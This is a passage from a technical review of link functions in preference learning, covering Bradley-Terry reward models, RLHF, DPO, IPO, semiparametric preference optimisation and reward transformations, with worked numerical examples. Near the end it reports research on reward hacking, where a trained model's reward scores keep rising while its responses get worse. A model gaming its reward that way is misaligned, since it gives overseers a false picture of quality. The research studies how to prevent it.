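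That replication also uses a Thurstone model, as do Trhlik and colleagues and *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the method to educational values. Nobody appears to have published a refit of the choices with a logistic or heavier-tailed link, so it is unclear how much the exchange rates depend on the normal link. Mazeika and colleagues released their code and data, which would make a refit fairly easy. A more informative test would be to ask a model to choose repeatedly between one Japanese life and 2, 5, 20 or 50 American lives and see where its choices switch.

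## Bradley-Terry rewards as the target of training

Developers of language models fit the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between responses to learn how to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of current training, alongside imitating example answers and practising on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Because the scores are the target of training, an error in their spacing can change how the trained model behaves.

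### From preferences to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. In an example from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One response bluntly tells the user to practise and get some sleep, while the other gives similar advice more warmly.

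Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The reward model is often a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review. Its training minimises the logistic loss

−log F(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where y₁ is the response that won the comparison, y₂ is the one that lost, and F is the logistic link. Since F gives the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed choice, minimising the total loss amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood.

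Reward-modelling datasets are much sparser than the data in the earlier cases. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compares them with a public chatbot contest in which 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. A response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to infer its score from comparisons of similar responses. These comparisons usually come from many annotators, and the model treats their disagreements as noise.

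In the last step, developers train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

The reference model is usually the model from before this step. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) the same probability for the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the trained model's responses, and is zero if training has changed nothing. The penalty limits how far the trained model can move from the reference model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and, as Lambert explains, training can optimise its reward too far.

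The best policy, as researchers call the rule by which a model chooses its responses, has a simple form. Suppose that, for some prompt, r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) is larger for one response than for another. Moving a little probability from the second response to the first would then increase the objective. At the optimum the quantity must be the same for every response, so

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

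where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1.

For example, suppose the reference model gives the blunt and the warm response equally often, and 99% of annotators prefer the warm one. Under a logistic link, the reward gap between the two is 4.60. With β = 1, the trained model gives the warm response 99% of the time, because the odds are exp(4.60), or about 99 to 1. With β = 2, the figure is 91%. Under a normal link, the gap is 2.33, and a model trained with β = 1 also gives the warm response 91% of the time. Changing the link from logistic to normal has nearly the same effect here as doubling the penalty.

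### The link inside direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. They rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one takes the difference between two responses. This is convenient because, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, computing Z(x) would require summing over an enormous number of possible responses. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

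−log F(β[log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))]).

The language model now serves as the reward model, and F is still the logistic link. Replacing that link with the cumulative normal distribution would give a Thurstone version of DPO.

The parameter β in this loss also contains an implicit assumption about the amount of noise. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β equals the KL penalty divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. Developers conventionally set the noise scale to 1, which also fixes the unit of the reward. If the annotators are twice as noisy as this assumes, the same β corresponds to twice the intended KL penalty.

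β also affects the speed of training. A smaller β should let the model move further from the reference model, but this held only up to a point when Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on a preference dataset called HelpSteer3. The final KL divergence per token (a word or part of a word) was 0.54 with β = 0.01 and 0.83 with β = 0.002. With still smaller values it fell again, and the smallest left the model close to where it had started. This happens because the initial slope of the loss is proportional to β, whether the link is logistic, normal or any other, so a very small β makes each training step tiny. A higher learning rate can partly compensate.

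### What each use needs from the scale

The uses of a reward differ in how much of the scale they depend on.

| Use | Changes to the reward that leave the result intact |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses to a prompt | Any change that keeps the order within each prompt |
| Maximising average reward within a KL budget | Adding a constant for each prompt, multiplying all rewards by one positive number |
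| Maximising average reward with a fixed KL penalty | Adding a constant for each prompt |
| Comparing two models' average rewards on the same prompts | Adding a constant for each prompt, multiplying all rewards by one positive number |
| Adding two kinds of reward, such as helpfulness and safety | Adding a constant for each prompt, multiplying both rewards by the same positive number |

These uses only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant for each prompt never matters. A reward of 5 for a poem and 3 for a recipe written for another prompt doesn't mean that the poem is better, because comparisons within single prompts leave each prompt's zero arbitrary.

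With a fixed KL penalty β, the common unit of the rewards matters because the optimal policy depends on r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. With a KL budget, the developer instead sets how far the policy may diverge from the reference model and adjusts β until the policy reaches that limit. Doubling every reward then doubles β and leaves the policy unchanged.

This removes much of the difference between links. Suppose the reference model gives three responses, A, B and a baseline, equally often, and people prefer A to the baseline 99% of the time and B to the baseline 60% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model gives each response.

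| Link and penalty | Baseline | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 97.5% |
| Normal, β = 1 | 8.0% | 10.3% | 81.7% |
| Normal, β adjusted to the same KL divergence | 0.9% | 1.5% | 97.5% |
| Cauchy, β adjusted to the same KL divergence | 1.2% | 1.3% | 97.6% |

With the penalty fixed, the model gives one of the two worse responses 18% of the time under the normal link and 2.5% of the time under the logistic link. With the KL divergence fixed, even the Cauchy link gives almost the same policy, although it puts A 98 times as far above the baseline as B, rather than 11 times.

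### One large improvement or ten small ones

The relative sizes of the gaps matter more when training involves trade-offs between prompts. Suppose a model could learn to ask a clarifying question before it answers. On one prompt, people prefer the response with the question 99% of the time. On ten others, they prefer the response without it 60% of the time. If all eleven prompts are equally common and the model must ask on all of them or none, asking raises the average reward only if the one large gap exceeds the sum of the ten small ones.

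| Link | One preference of 99% | Ten preferences of 60% | Higher average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.60 | 4.05 | With the habit |
| Normal | 2.33 | 2.53 | Without it |
| Cauchy | 31.8 | 3.2 | With the habit |

The logistic and normal links lead to opposite decisions from the same preferences, because the decision depends on whether the large gap is more than ten times the small one. The ratio is 9.2 under the normal link and 11.3 under the logistic, whatever the unit.

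Counting wins also involves a choice of scale. A model with the habit would win 99% of comparisons on one prompt and 40% on the other ten, an average of 45%, so it would lose overall. Averaging win rates treats an increase from 50% to 60% as equal to one from 89% to 99%. In this example, the ten small preferences together count about twice as much as the large one.

This conflict does not arise if the model can learn each prompt separately. It can then ask the question where people like it and leave it out elsewhere, and the developer needs to know only which response is better on each prompt. A fixed KL penalty also keeps the prompts separate, because the best policy for each prompt depends only on that prompt's rewards. The size of the reward gap then determines how far the model moves on that prompt, without affecting the others.

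A KL budget shared by all prompts does create competition, because moving further on one prompt leaves less of the budget for the rest. Suppose the reference model gives both responses equally often on each of the eleven prompts, and the budget is as large as the KL divergence that the logistic link produces with β = 1. The trained model would then give the preferred response this often:

| Link | On the prompt with a 99% preference | On each of the other ten |
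|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 99.0% | 60.0% |
| Normal | 98.2% | 60.8% |
| Cauchy | Almost 100% | 58.5% |

The logistic and normal policies differ by less than one percentage point, so the link shifts the balance between prompts but reverses nothing. The reversal occurs only with an all-or-nothing choice. Real training lies in between, because all prompts share the model's parameters, but a large model can still learn to treat clearly different prompts differently. A change that helps on one kind of prompt often carries over to others, especially if training is short or adjusts only a small part of the model.

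Developers also make all-or-nothing choices outside training, such as when they save several versions of a model and release the one with the highest average reward. If one version is much better on a few prompts and another is slightly better on many, the choice of link can determine which one they release.

The training algorithm can change the spacing again. The original form of group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within that group. If a model gives each of two responses half the time, their scores become +1 and −1 whether the original gap was 0.41 or 4.60. In the clarifying-question example, each of the ten small preferences would then push the model as hard at the start of training as the large one. The link hardly matters in this case because the algorithm has discarded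 the sizes of the gaps.

### Whether preserving the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. The purpose of a reward model is to find good responses, so they consider it enough to learn the true reward up to an order-preserving transformation, a requirement they call order consistency. Such a transformation may change the predicted choice probabilities, but they write that it "won't affect optimization results".

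Sun and colleagues make the weak assumption that annotators are more likely to choose correctly as the true gap between two responses grows, which both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models satisfy. They show that, under further conditions, a model that agrees with almost all of the annotators' choices will also agree with the true order of most pairs.

They propose a simpler method that satisfies the requirement. A developer labels each response as a winner or a loser and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, instead of modelling pairs. A response's reward is the classifier's estimate of the log-odds that it wins. Developers can therefore use standard tools such as decision trees, which don't fit easily into a Bradley-Terry model.

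The full version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), compares the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. The responses came from three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and from further-trained versions of those models. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Sun and colleagues treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward and used them to simulate the annotators. To test each new reward model, they took the response it scored highest out of 500 and measured that response's true reward.

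The classifiers beat the Bradley-Terry model at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons when the annotators' accuracy was held constant. In another test, with 40,000 comparisons, the share of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 38%, which Sun and colleagues consider realistic for human annotators. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell more than the classifiers' as that share rose.

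The simulated annotators made their errors according to a logistic curve, so Bradley-Terry's noise model was correct, yet it did worse than the classifiers in most of the comparisons. These results are therefore not evidence against the logistic link. The classifiers' advantage must come from how well each method learns from limited data.

Picking the best of 500 responses also requires only their order within a prompt, so the experiments test the argument in a case where it holds. Sun and colleagues say that order is sufficient in settings such as sampling-based optimisation, which includes best-of-n selection. They also mention contextual bandits, where an algorithm picks one action in each situation. If it can pick a different action each time without restriction, it needs to know only which action is best.

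Under a KL budget, distorted rewards can reduce the improvement from training even if they rank every response correctly. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model and have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but a reward model scores them 0, 1.9 and 2. The reference model's average true reward is 1. Training on the true rewards with β = 1 raises it to 1.58. Training on the distorted scores with the same KL divergence raises it to only 1.47, because the trained model gives the second response 45% of the time instead of 24%. The distortion removes 18% of the possible improvement.

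The reversal with the clarifying question shows that the order of rewards is also not enough to compare their averages. If the worse response to each of the eleven prompts has a reward of 0, the logistic and normal scores put all 22 responses in the same order. But the habit of asking a clarifying question raises the average reward under one model and lowers it under the other.

The classifier's gaps can differ from the Bradley-Terry gaps even when annotators follow the logistic link exactly. Suppose a model gives each of two responses half the time, and annotators compare two random samples from it. Half the pairs then contain the same response twice, and their wins split evenly. If people prefer the better response 99% of the time, it wins 74.5% of its comparisons, and the classifier's gap between the two responses is 2.14, compared with a Bradley-Terry gap of 4.60. If they prefer it 60%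 of the time, the two gaps are almost the same, at 0.40 and 0.41. One large preference therefore equals 5.3 small ones instead of 11.3, so the ten small preferences outweigh it on the classifier's scale.

The full version also recommends comparing responses to different prompts. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, which makes annotators' choices less reliable. In the simulations, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, with the largest gains when responses to the same prompt were similar. Such comparisons would also give all prompts a common zero, though none of the uses in the table requires one. A person's preference for a poem over a recipe would be harder to interpret, and the simulations could not clarify its meaning because the simulated annotators already had a score for every response.

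### Learning the policy without knowing the link

Kallus starts from the other side, by asking what a developer with a KL budget needs to know. He keeps the assumption that choices depend on the gap in reward but leaves the link F unspecified. He also skips the separate reward model, as DPO does, and works with the quantity

t = log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)).

The index t measures how much more the probability of the first response has risen in training than that of the second. The formula for the reward implies that, for the best policy, t equals the reward gap divided by β. The probability that people prefer the first response is then F(βt), so the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through t. Economists call this a single-index model.

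DPO assumes that the function connecting t to choices is logistic. Kallus lets it be any increasing function, which also absorbs β. The data then can't determine the unit of t, but the unit isn't needed because the KL budget determines how far the model should move. After training, the developer rescales the policy until it meets the budget. The constant for each prompt drops out, as in DPO.

The remaining question is whether the choices determine the shape of the scale. Not knowing the link does no harm if any two policies that fit the choices equally well, each with its own link, become the same policy after rescaling. The theorem on scales with unknown links guarantees this when prompts have at least three responses with a rich enough range of gaps. If every prompt had only two possible responses, one could stretch large gaps relative to small ones and change the link to compensate. The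 stretched scale would divide the budget between prompts differently, as in the example with eleven prompts.

Two other assumptions matter in practice. The first is that the language model is flexible enough to represent the best policy. If it is not, Kallus expects each of his methods to produce a different approximation. The second is that the noise has the same distribution for all prompts and responses, which would be false if, for example, annotators judged long answers less reliably than short ones.

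If the noise can vary in this way and we assume only that annotators are right more often than wrong, their choices show only which response is better. Kallus discusses methods that use only this information. They can find a reward that orders the responses correctly, but he notes that it may lead to a different policy than the true reward would. Order consistency has the same limit.

### Three ways to fit the policy

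Kallus proposes three methods under the name semiparametric preference optimisation (SPO).

Profiled SPO alternates between finding the increasing function that best predicts the choices from the current values of t and adjusting the policy with this function in place of the logistic link. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) uses the same curve-fitting algorithm to learn a link for the strengths of players. Kallus proves that profiled SPO finds the right policy with unlimited data, but does not show how fast the error shrinks. The fitted link tends to be a step function, which makes the policy hard to adjust in small increments.

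Orthogonalised SPO estimates the link by local averaging. To predict the choice in a comparison with t = 0.8, it calculates how often people preferred the first response in other comparisons with t close to 0.8. Its advantage is that small errors in this estimate have an even smaller effect on the policy, roughly in proportion to their square. The method can't distinguish a policy from its exact opposite, so the developer has to check afterwards whether higher values of t go with more wins.

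Ranking SPO looks for a policy in which t, the gap between two responses, tends to be higher when people preferred the first response than when they preferred the second. This objective depends on the order of the gaps, whereas order consistency concerns only the order of the responses. Because the method compares gaps across pairs of responses, it recovers cardinal information without a link function.

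The exact ranking criterion changes in jumps, so Kallus replaces it with a smooth one. Let s be the value of t for the winner over the loser. Leaving out β, DPO minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−s)) over comparisons. The practical version of ranking SPO minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−(s + s′))) over pairs of comparisons, where s and s′ are the values for the two comparisons in a pair. This version uses the logistic function again, but for computational convenience, and the guarantees for exact ranking do not carry over directly.

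Orthogonalised SPO has much stronger theoretical guarantees than exact ranking. In one case with fairly complex policies, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as much data with orthogonalised SPO and about 4,000 times as much with exact ranking.

### Experiments with a link that is wrong on purpose

Kallus tested the methods on simulated annotators whose choices followed the link

P = ½ F(k(u − s)) + ½ F(k(u + s)),

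where u is the true gap in reward, F is the logistic function and k sets the steepness. With s = 0 this is an ordinary logistic link. Larger values of s flatten the curve around zero. The same curve arises if annotators have a habit of adding s to the value of whichever response comes first and the order is random.

The first experiment used an artificial problem with ten possible actions, 20 variables describing each situation and k = 4. With s = 1.5, the highest value, people choose the better action 56% of the time when the gap is 1, 75% when it is 1.5 and 94% when it is 2. The logistic link would convert these shares into gaps of 0.24, 1.10 and 2.76. The largest gap would then appear to be 11.5 times the smallest instead of twice the smallest.

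Each method trained a small neural network on 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated this 1,000 times. He compared the average true rewards at a KL divergence of 0.2. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As s rose, DPO's reward fell, and so did that of ranking SPO, which uses a logistic criterion, though only after small values of s. Profiled SPO did less well overall, but its reward changed little with s. Orthogonalised SPO had the highest reward at every value of s.

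In the second experiment, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the true rewards, and Kallus simulated the choices with the same kind of link. He ran each training method four times and compared the rewards at a KL divergence of 0.5.

The results were similar but noisier. DPO matched the other methods under a logistic link and fell behind as the link became less logistic. Of the three alternatives, ranking SPO varied least between runs this time. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because the experiment was small. Each evaluation used 64 prompts from the same set as the training prompts.

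For any given s, the link in this experiment was also closer to logistic. Kallus rescaled the reward gaps to a standard deviation of 1 and set k to 1, which makes the flat part of the curve much less pronounced. With s = 1.5, gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 give choice shares of 57%, 65% and 80%. The logistic link converts these shares into gaps of 0.30, 0.62 and 1.37, which are nearly in the correct proportions. At this value of s, the inferred gaps are therefore wrong mostly by a constant factor, which the KL budget removes.

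Some of DPO's disadvantage may instead come from how briefly the models were trained. Each run updated the model only 25 times, so probably none of the methods reached the optimum of its loss. Noisier choices or a differently shaped loss can change how much a model learns in so few updates, even if the link would make little difference after longer training.

### Testing the link on human preferences

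Kallus and Sun et al. use simulated annotators in all their experiments, so their results show the effects a wrong link can have, but not how inaccurate the logistic link is for human annotators. Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs use a real preference dataset but keep the logistic link throughout.

A direct test would be to train the same model on the same human comparisons with different links and have people judge the results. The trained models would need to be compared at the same KL divergence, because the links produce rewards in different units. The learning rates would also need adjusting. With the same β, the loss is initially 1.6 times as steep under a standard normal link as under a logistic one, so the model would learn faster at first for reasons unrelated to the shape of the noise. The choice of prompts also matters, because the link has the most effect when some preferences are lopsided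 and one model must serve many kinds of prompts.

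## Whether reward gaps measure how much better a response is

Developers infer a reward gap from how often people prefer one response to another. The inference is least reliable when nearly everyone agrees, because the size of the gap then depends on a few dissenting choices.

Let p be the share of choices for the better response and x the reward gap, so that p = F(x). A small increase in the gap raises the share by that amount times F′(x), the slope of the link. Conversely, the gap changes 1/F′(x) times as fast as the share. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so under that link the rate is

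1/(p(1 − p)).

Under the normal link, the rate is 1 divided by the height of the normal curve at x.

| Share preferring the better response | Rate under the logistic link | Rate under the normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 11 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 101 | 37.5 |
| 99.9% | 1,001 | 297 |

Under the logistic link, raising the probability that a response is preferred from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the reward gap, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. The gap increases with this probability 25 times as fast at 99% as at 50% under the logistic link, and 15 times as fast under the normal link. The two links use different units, so these ratios can be compared between them but the sizes of the gaps can't.

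### Predictions that depend on a few dissenters

Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how this affects predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose people prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model predicts the choice between A and B from the difference between the A–C and B–C reward gaps, which are both large. If the trained model gives 98% for B over C and 98.01% for A over C, it predicts that A beats B 50% of the time. If it gives 99.99% for A over C instead, that prediction rises to 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) A normal link would give 50% and 95%, so switching to one does not remove the problem.

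They prove that the problem affects Fechnerian models with smooth links in general, provided that no finite gap makes a choice certain. For any number M, there are choice shares at which the predicted share changes more than M times as fast as one of the observed shares. Their formula for the Bradley-Terry model implies that, if the two observed shares are equally likely to take any value, the prediction changes more than ten times as fast in only 0.3% of combinations. But the situation in the example, where two good responses both beat a bad one, is ordinary. Comparing the two good responses directly would avoid the problem.

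Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In every training set, the first animal beat the second in 99% of examples. The rate at which the second beat the third varied between training sets, from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. No example compared the first with the third. A Bradley-Terry model predicts that the first animal's share against the third jumps from 0% to 84% when the second animal's share against the third rises from 0% to 5%. The trained models did show jumps from near 0 to near 1, but some occurred where the theory does not predict them. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimisation caused the mismatch.

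One proposal is to ask people to rank three or more options at once, because the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive to the scores. However, the standard model of such rankings implies a Bradley-Terry model for every pair, so its pairwise predictions remain just as sensitive.

### Unanimous preferences and the KL penalty

If everyone prefers one response, the Bradley-Terry model can match the data only with an infinite reward gap. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy then never gives the losing response, however large the KL penalty. The same holds for the normal and Cauchy links.

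The penalty's effect weakens well before that point. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often. If 75% of people prefer the first, doubling β from 1 to 2 lowers its share of the trained model's responses from 75% to 63%. If 99.99% prefer it, the same change lowers its share only from 99.99% to 99.0%.

Small samples are often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one annotator, so their labels are always unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model gives some protection, because in practice it underfits the data and its reward gaps stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

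They propose a more general objective that maximises the average of

Ψ(P(y over y′)) − β × KL divergence from the reference model,

where y comes from the trained model, y′ comes from a fixed comparison distribution, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as in RLHF and DPO. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(P) = P. A response's reward is then its average win rate, which lies between 0 and 1.

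When there are two responses and the comparison distribution draws them equally often, their rewards differ by p − ½, where p is the probability that the first is preferred to the second. A unanimous preference therefore gives a gap of 0.5. If the reference model also gives the two responses equally often, the trained model gives the preferred one 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 0.1, so the penalty still has an effect when the preference is unanimous.

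Let t again be the log of the factor by which training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives IPO's loss for each comparison as (βt − ½)². DPO's loss keeps falling as t grows, whereas IPO's rises again once t exceeds 1/(2β). Azar and colleagues describe small artificial problems in which DPO overfits and IPO does not.

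IPO makes no assumption about noise, and the survey calls it free of a preference model, but it still relies on a rule for how much better one response is than another. The rule is to count percentage points above 50%, so a 99% preference counts 4.9 times as much as a 60% preference, compared with 11.3 times under the logistic link and 9.2 times under the normal.

The rewards also depend on the comparison distribution. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the role of this distribution from that of the reference model. If A beats B 75% of the time and the distribution contains only these two in equal numbers, their rewards differ by 0.25. Adding nonsense responses that both always beat, until they make up 90% of the distribution, shrinks the difference to 0.025.

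*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO limits only the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses. With either IPO or DPO, both probabilities could fall together while the model learns to give a third response that nobody has judged.

### Flattening the reward above a reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the Bradley-Terry reward model but deliberately change its scale before training. They start from the goal that the trained model should respond as the reference model would if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response y to a prompt x should then be proportional to

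π₀(y|x) × P(good | x, y).

In the policy proportional to π₀(y|x) × P(good | x, y)^(1/β), the exponent 1/β controls how strongly training favours good responses. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for any reward u is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(u/β). The two policies are the same if u = log P(good | x, y).

Wang and colleagues call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that preference, so the new reward is

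u(x, y) = log F(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref is the score of the reference response and F is the logistic function. Well below the reference, u rises almost one for one with r. Above it, u levels off towards zero.

The transformation has to subtract the reference score because the zero of each prompt's rewards is arbitrary. Suppose two responses have rewards of −2 and 2. Without the subtraction, their values of log F differ by 2. Adding 5 to both rewards would not change any predicted choice, but the values of log F would then differ by only 0.05.

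In an example from the paper, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the original rewards raises the second response's probability ten times as much as the first's. After the transformation, the factor is 1.01, but it is still ten for responses that beat the reference 0.1% and 1% of the time.

The new reward also depends less on the link. It is the logarithm of the share of comparisons in which people choose the response over the reference, and researchers could measure that share. A model with a normal link would give the same value if it fitted the share equally well and the transformation used the normal F. The two links could still give different values for responses that nobody had compared with the reference.

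### Adding helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers often add the scores of several reward models. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The sum of the Bradley-Terry gaps is 4.39 for both, so training favours neither. This tie depends on the logistic link, because under a normal link the sums would be 2.56 and 2.20.

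Adding the transformed rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities. If judgments of the two qualities are independent for a given response, the product is the probability that the response is good on both. That probability is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second, so training with β = 1 favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train the reward model and the other half to train the language model. The reference for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses. Two other models judged the results.

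For each quality separately, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the original at every KL divergence tested. Models trained on it also relied less on writing lists and telling users to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models favoured. Subtracting the reference alone did not change performance, as the theory predicts, and taking the log-sigmoid alone made it worse.

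The sum of transformed rewards also did better than a weighted sum of the original ones, even though Wang and colleagues tried nine weights and reported the best. It also did better when used to pick the best of up to 191 responses, so the advantage does not come only from training. Their measure favours the method by design, though, because a response counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities.

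Wang and colleagues give two reasons to flatten the top of the scale. People may care little whether a good response becomes slightly better, and the reward model's scores may not distinguish between such responses. The decline in lists and stock advice supports the second reason but does not show how much people value improvements to an already good response.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared this transformation with several others in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They proposed dropping the logarithm and using F(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference responses. This average is the response's estimated win rate against the reference model, so it resembles the reward in IPO. They trained Google's Gemma2-2B for one pass through the data, then had another language model compare its responses with those of the starting model.

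| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% |
| Standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, centred | 70.8% |

The original reward led to severe reward hacking, in which the model's scores keep rising while its responses get worse. The log-sigmoid version prevented this, but the trained model was still slightly worse than the starting model.

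Rescaling by the minimum and maximum did almost as well as the sigmoid. At any given moment, this rescaling only shifts and scales the reward, so the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. Fu and colleagues used the same KL penalty throughout, so shrinking the reward had the same effect as raising the penalty. They also found that a larger penalty improved the win rate with the original reward. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the change in scale rather than the sigmoid's shape.

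They also offer an explanation unrelated to preferences. Their training algorithm uses a second network to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. The sigmoid helped less with group relative policy optimisation, which has no such network. It also did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training and mainly kept later versions from deteriorating.

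### Spelling errors and medical errors

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a more basic objection to reward gaps. Almost everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and almost everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. If 99% of people have each preference, the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements a reward gap of 4.60, although the medical improvement matters far more.

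Replacing the logistic link would not help, because every Fechnerian model assigns the same gap to any two pairs with the same preference share. The gap measures how reliably people choose the better response. It measures the importance of the difference only if the noise, in units of importance, is equally large on every prompt. The spelling error breaks this condition because it is easy to see but matters little.

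They also prove that no training method can always find the best model from ordinal data. The proof uses two models, each better on one of two prompts. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their ordinal data would be identical, so no method could choose the right model for both developers. The proof treats each answer as a fixed fact about which response is better and leaves out how often each response is chosen, so the argument against Bradley-Terry depends on the spelling example.

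*When Distance Distracts*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies a separate distortion in how reward models learn their gaps. The size of each update to a Bradley-Terry reward model depends on how differently the network represents the two responses, as well as on its prediction error. Pairs that the network represents similarly get weak updates even when it ranks them wrongly. Two responses that differ only in one digit of a medicine's dose could be such a pair. Rescaling the updates raised performance on a benchmark's reasoning questions by more than 5%.

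### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers to judge more than 25,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset and a public chatbot contest. The labellers chose the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other, though they never actually paid. Some labellers instead gave values relative to a standard improvement worth 1, and the dataset combines both kinds of answer. Stating an amount made each judgment take roughly 6% to 10% longer.

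One labeller gave a value of 6.34 to replacing the output "#NAME?" with a proper answer about data structures. A pair of adequate explanations of "nuclear family" received 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum changed the DPO loss to train on these amounts. Their version, cardinal DPO, minimises the squared difference between the stated amount and the reward gap implied by the language model. On held-out pairs, its mean squared error was 56% lower than ordinary DPO's.

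This figure overstates how badly the Bradley-Terry gaps did, because Cardinal DPO minimises this error and DPO does not. Gaps exactly proportional to the stated amounts but twice as large would have a substantial error, even though they would lead to the same policy under a KL budget. Predicting zero for every pair would also cut the error by 50% if the stated amounts averaged zero and DPO's gaps varied as much as the amounts but were unrelated to them. A correlation between the gaps and the stated amounts would be a better test.

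Whitfill and Slocum also found that the distribution of stated amounts is more peaked than the logistic and has thinner tails. They count this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. It is weak evidence about the link, because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of the same pair, while the distribution of amounts across thousands of pairs also depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

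### What training on stated amounts changed

The most direct experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Each method chose a mixture of the two models, and Whitfill and Slocum counted the choice as correct if it gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred. Because one weight applies to all three prompts, DPO in effect picks the model that wins on most of them, while Cardinal DPO picks the one with the higher total of stated amounts.

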